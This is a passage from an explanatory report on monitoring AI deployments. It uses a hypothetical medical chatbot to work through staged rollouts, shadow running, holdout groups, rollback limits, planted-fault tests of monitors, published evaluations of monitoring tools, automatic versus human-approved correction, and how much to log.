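In a staged rollout, the operator releases a change to a small share of users, then to more users in steps. Suppose the version with the faulty drug reference makes an extra 2% of answers harmful, and the grader misses all of them. The operator takes six days to find and reverse the fault: one to collect a sample, three to get the pharmacists' verdicts, and two to confirm the problem, get approval and restore the earlier version.

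If everyone has the new version, it gives 20,000 harmful answers a day, or 120,000 in six days. If only 1% of users have it, the six-day total is 1,200. Authorising the reversal in advance could save most of the last two days, preventing nearly 40,000 harmful answers in the full release and nearly 400 in the 1% rollout.

However, a small group also produces fewer observations, so detection may take longer. Suppose one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to a user report, and the operator needs ten reports to recognise a pattern. If a full release produces 20 reports a day, ten arrive within half a day. A 1% rollout would produce one every five days, so ten would take 50 days. In both cases, the chatbot gives 10,000 harmful answers by the tenth report. A smaller rollout therefore reduces the harm done during fixed delays, such as the pharmacists' three days, but not the harm done before a given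 number of reports arrives.

Random samples avoid this problem because the operator chooses how many answers to examine. Pharmacists can judge 400 answers a day from the 10,000 in the 1% group as easily as from a million. If 0.5% of answers are normally harmful, they will find about two a day, and about ten when the faulty version raises the rate to 2.5%. An alarm set to go off at six or more harmful answers a day would catch this fault on any given day about 93% of the time. Early stages of a rollout should therefore rely more on sampled review than on complaints.

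The minimum length of a stage follows from the delay. Let *L* be the length of the stage in days, *D* the delay before a verdict arrives, and *w* the number of days of answers the operator needs to judge. When the stage ends, answers from the last *D* days still have no verdict, so the operator can judge only *L* − *D* days of answers. This must be at least *w*, which gives

L ≥ D + w

If the decision depends on several channels, the one with the largest *D* + *w* sets the limit. A stage shorter than a channel's *D* gives the operator no evidence from that channel.

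For the 2% fault, *D* is three days and *w* is one, so the stage must last at least four days, plus time to make the decision. To catch a rise from 0.5% to 1%, the operator needs about 2,000 verdicts, according to the sample-size formula. At 400 a day, collecting them takes five days, so the stage must last at least eight days.

Widening the release too soon removes most of the benefit. Suppose the operator releases the faulty version to 1% of users for two days, to 10% for the next two, and then to everyone. The first widening happens before any pharmacist has returned a verdict on the new version. The first verdicts arrive just as the full release begins, and staff take two more days to confirm the fault and reverse it. The chatbot gives 400 harmful answers in the first stage, 4,000 in the second and 40,000 in the third. The total of 44,400 is 37 times what it would have been if the operator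 had stayed at 1% for all six days.

The operator must also decide what evidence it needs before each expansion of the release. Moving from 1% to 10% might depend only on evidence from the pharmacists and doctors, while the final step also depends on the survey, which takes ten days. Reports from poison centres take too long to be a condition of release, so the operator has to keep collecting them afterwards.

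Long stages also delay good changes. Three eight-day stages delay a full release by 24 days, which is hard to justify if the change repairs a dangerous fault. In that case, the operator can switch off the faulty function for everyone and test the repair in stages. The operator should also avoid releasing another change to the same group during a stage, because overlapping changes make the cause of a fault harder to find, as they did in both Claude episodes. Anthropic's promise to release risky changes gradually will help only if each stage lasts long enough.

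### Shadow running and holdout groups

Shadow running works like the silent period before a hospital starts using a model. The software sends a copy of each live request to the new version and records its answer, but users see only the current version's answer. Pharmacists can compare the two versions on the same 400 requests. The comparison would have revealed the wrong doses without giving them to anyone. Copying 1% of requests is enough and avoids doubling the computing bill.

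However, a shadow version doesn't affect the conversation. The user's second message responds to the current version's first answer, so the operator can't learn from the test whether people misunderstand the new version or stop asking it questions. Agents are also harder to test this way. If the chatbot can book appointments, the operator has to simulate the booking system, or the shadow version will make a second booking for every patient.

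A holdout group reveals effects that appear only after release. For example, the operator might keep a random 2% of users on the earlier version for three months and survey both groups about whether they put off seeing a doctor. As in an A/B test, outside events such as winter illnesses affect both groups alike.

A holdout group of 2% of users is of little use for comparing rare harms. If pharmacies report 30 serious cases a month among the other 98%, the operator should expect fewer than one a month in the holdout group, even if the two versions are equally dangerous. Each serious case therefore needs its own investigation. A holdout is also wrong when the new version corrects a known danger, because it would leave some users exposed to that danger.

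### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback stops new harm from the faulty version, but a person who has already taken a double dose still needs medical help. The operator therefore has to keep a way to warn people who received wrong answers.

Data changed by the new version can also remain after a rollback. Suppose the new version saved summaries of users' medicines with some wrong doses. The earlier version will read those summaries and repeat the errors, or fail because it can't read the new format. The operator can reduce this risk by storing the new version's data separately until the rollout is complete.

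Other systems may also have come to depend on the new version. If a pharmacy's app now expects each dose in a separate field, restoring the earlier version could leave that field empty. The data coming in from other systems may have changed too. In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) describe an alert that leads an operator to discover that another service has changed how it encodes an input, and they suggest that reverting the deployment may be the quickest remedy. But that works only if the earlier deployment can handle the data now coming in.

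The operator should record the model, its instructions, its documents and its filters as one version. Otherwise, a rollback might restore the old model but leave a faulty drug reference in place. Practising rollbacks on a small group shows how long they take and whether the earlier version still runs.

### Verifying the remedy and answering the people affected

After rolling back to the earlier version, staff replay the requests that produced wrong doses, and pharmacists judge a new sample of live answers. Their verdicts still take three days, so the operator can't confirm the fix the same afternoon. About two harmful answers in 400 would be normal, while ten would suggest that some users still have the faulty version or that the reference was only one of several causes. Staff should sort complaints by the date of the answer rather than the date they arrive.

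The operator then tells the people who reported the fault what it found, when it fixed the problem and how to report the problem if it happens again. Their replies provide another check on the fix, because they know which question went wrong. People who received a wrong dose but never complained need a warning as soon as the pharmacists confirm the error, because waiting for the fix could leave them taking the wrong dose for days.

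### Planting known faults

An operator can test the loop by planting faults whose start times it knows. For the chatbot, a small team copies part of the live traffic into a test stream, alters some of the answers and sends the stream through the usual graders and reviewers. No user receives an altered answer. The staff on duty aren't told which alarms come from planted faults until they have ordered a response. The team then applies that response only to the test stream.

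Naveed and colleagues recommend testing a feedback loop by deliberately introducing corrupted data, document retrieval failures, incorrect tool use and combinations of faults in different components. A team can also submit a fake user complaint or cut off a log, because a broken channel looks much like a working one when there are no problems to report.

Suppose the team plants 40 faults over eight weeks and allows 14 days to detect each one.

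| Planted fault | Planted | Detected | Median time to alarm | Median time to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in 2% of answers | 20 | 18 | 5 hours | 19 hours |
| Wrong doses in 0.2% of answers | 20 | 7 | More than 14 days | More than 14 days |

The medians include the missed faults, which count as taking more than 14 days. Taking the median of only the seven small faults that staff detected would make the loop look faster than it is. For the large faults, most of the delay comes after the alarm, so shortening the chain of approval would help more than speeding up the grader. With 18 detections out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

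The operator measures false alarms on unaltered traffic. Suppose 30 other alarms go off during the eight weeks and staff find a real fault behind four of them. Then 13% of those alarms are correct. Including the alarms for the 25 planted faults that were detected would raise the share to 53%, but that figure would depend mainly on how many faults the team chose to plant.

Planted faults tend to resemble the faults the monitor's designers had in mind. People who didn't build the monitor should therefore choose some of them, and the team should include faults from past incidents. Even then, a good result is little evidence that the monitor would catch a kind of fault nobody has imagined.

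A similar test can expose a badly chosen setting before anyone relies on it. Nigenda and colleagues tested an alarm for bias in a model trained on census data, running the test 100 times at each sample size. With about 2,000 records, the alarm was almost always right. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when the bias was high or within the allowed range, and slightly less often when it was medium. They judged this sufficient and set the sample size to 200. But if the alarm wrongly went off in even 10% of hourly checks, staff would receive more than two false alarms a day. The monitor is no longer open to new customers, according to AWS's *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*.

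### How well have monitors been tested?

There is little published evidence that monitoring works. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present an approach or a tool. Of these, 45 report no evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report a live one.

Eight of the 24 academic sources that present an approach or tool report a live evaluation, compared with one of the 54 other sources, many of which are the websites of companies selling monitoring tools. One such company, Sentry, claims that its product helps resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but the review found no evaluation behind claims of this kind. The tools may work, but without evaluations a buyer can't tell how well. The problem is worse for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources come from outside academic publishing. The review did not grade the quality of its sources or check their results.

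AlerTiger, one of the nine with a live evaluation, monitors most of LinkedIn's production models. Each day, the system calculates statistics for a model's inputs and scores, such as their averages and the share of missing values. One part of a neural network predicts the normal range from the previous 14 or 28 days, and another estimates whether the latest value is abnormal. The system then emails the model's owners.

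Xu and colleagues tested AlerTiger on data from more than 1,000 models, which contained 18 periods with a known problem. It detected all 18 and raised about 20 false alarms, so 47% of its alarms were correct. ARIMA, a simpler standard method that forecasts a series from its own past, found 17 and raised about 21 false alarms. Prophet, a widely used forecasting tool, also found all 18, with about 23 false alarms. AlerTiger's clearest advantage over Prophet was speed, since it needed 35 minutes of computing and Prophet needed 14 hours.

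The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears. Model owners had recognised or tried to fix all 18 problems, so faults that nobody noticed could not count as misses. And a system that misses 15% of faults would still detect 18 out of 18 about 5% of the time. The researchers ran the comparison on recorded production data with AlerTiger's alert filters turned off, so the results don't show how many false alarms LinkedIn's engineers receive. They also report that fixing problems found by AlerTiger led to significant business gains, but give no figures.

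AlerTiger's usual settings ignore problems that last less than two days and models that handle less than 3% of a product's traffic. It also needs 14 days of history. These settings make sense for reducing unimportant alerts across thousands of models, but the chatbot's operator would get no alarm during a staged rollout's eight-day stage at 1% of traffic. A new version needs a different monitor that can immediately compare it with the version it will replace.

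Evidence about complete loops is scarcer still. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and concludes that few test their methods in realistic production, and that the methods rarely connect signals from a running system with the people accountable for it in a closed loop. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which papers to include, so the selection involved considerable judgement, but their conclusion agrees with the larger review's.

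### Automatic or human-approved correction

Automatic correction saves the time it takes to reach a person, but it also acts on false alarms without anyone checking them. It is therefore best suited to actions that restrict the system and are easy to undo. If 5% of the chatbot's requests concern doses, switching off those answers for an hour by mistake would send about 2,100 people to a pharmacist instead. That would inconvenience them, but the harm would be small compared with that of an hour of wrong doses.

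Blocking a release before it finishes is even safer, because users keep the version they already have. Nirujan and colleagues describe release software that checks a new model against written rules and automatically blocks it if it fails a safety threshold or its origin can't be verified.

Actions that expose more people to a change need human approval. These include widening a rollout, raising an alarm threshold and turning answers about doses back on. Retraining needs approval too, although software often does it automatically. In a simulation by Nigenda and colleagues, retraining a model when its errors rose gave better accuracy than retraining it the same number of times on a fixed schedule. But this approach depends on accurate error measurements. If doctors' responses to a model have changed the outcomes, automatic retraining can remove a useful warning.

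People can also manipulate automatic actions, and one action can trigger another. A group of users could file hundreds of false complaints to force a rollback, so a rise in complaints should pause a rollout and page someone, but not reverse a version that everyone already uses. Limiting automatic rollbacks to one a day would keep the software from switching back and forth between two versions that both set off alarms.

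Naveed and colleagues propose that the software first recommend a response, then carry it out when a person approves, and act alone only after its choices have proved correct. The amount of proof should match the possible harm. By the rule of three, 60 correct recommendations in a row are still consistent with an error rate of up to 5%. That rate may be acceptable for pausing a rollout, but not for changing the advice given to patients.

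Human approval can also fail. A person who has approved 50 correct recommendations may approve the next one without reading it. A Waymo remote assistant gave a wrong answer to a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus. A team can measure how carefully staff check recommendations by planting some that they should reject.

### How much to log

Wide logging lets operators investigate harms that nobody foresaw. If an unforeseen fault affects one in 100,000 answers, 90 days of complete logs will contain about 900 cases. A random 1% of conversations will contain about nine, which may be enough to confirm a suspicion but too few to show which patients or medicines are involved.

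But complete logs would also put the privacy of 90 million medical requests at risk. Computing load is seldom the strongest reason for collecting less data. When Nigenda and colleagues turned on data collection for models on Amazon's service, processor and memory use changed by less than 1%. Protecting privacy is harder, and Naveed and colleagues list detecting drift without exposing individual records as an unsolved problem.

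The operator can record technical details, such as the time, language and software version, for every request, and keep the full text only of flagged conversations and a random sample. It can also let users attach a conversation to a complaint, so that the evidence is available even if the complaint arrives late. The operator has to keep the sampled text until the slowest check that uses it is finished. If clinicians take seven days to judge an answer, for example, it cannot be deleted after five. Keeping it for a year would need a separate justification.

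An operator may have reason to sample more conversations in the first weeks after a major release, with a fixed date for returning to the smaller sample. It should tell users about the change and restrict who can read the additional conversations. If nobody has used a type of record in an investigation or a planted-fault test for a year, the operator has good reason to stop collecting it.
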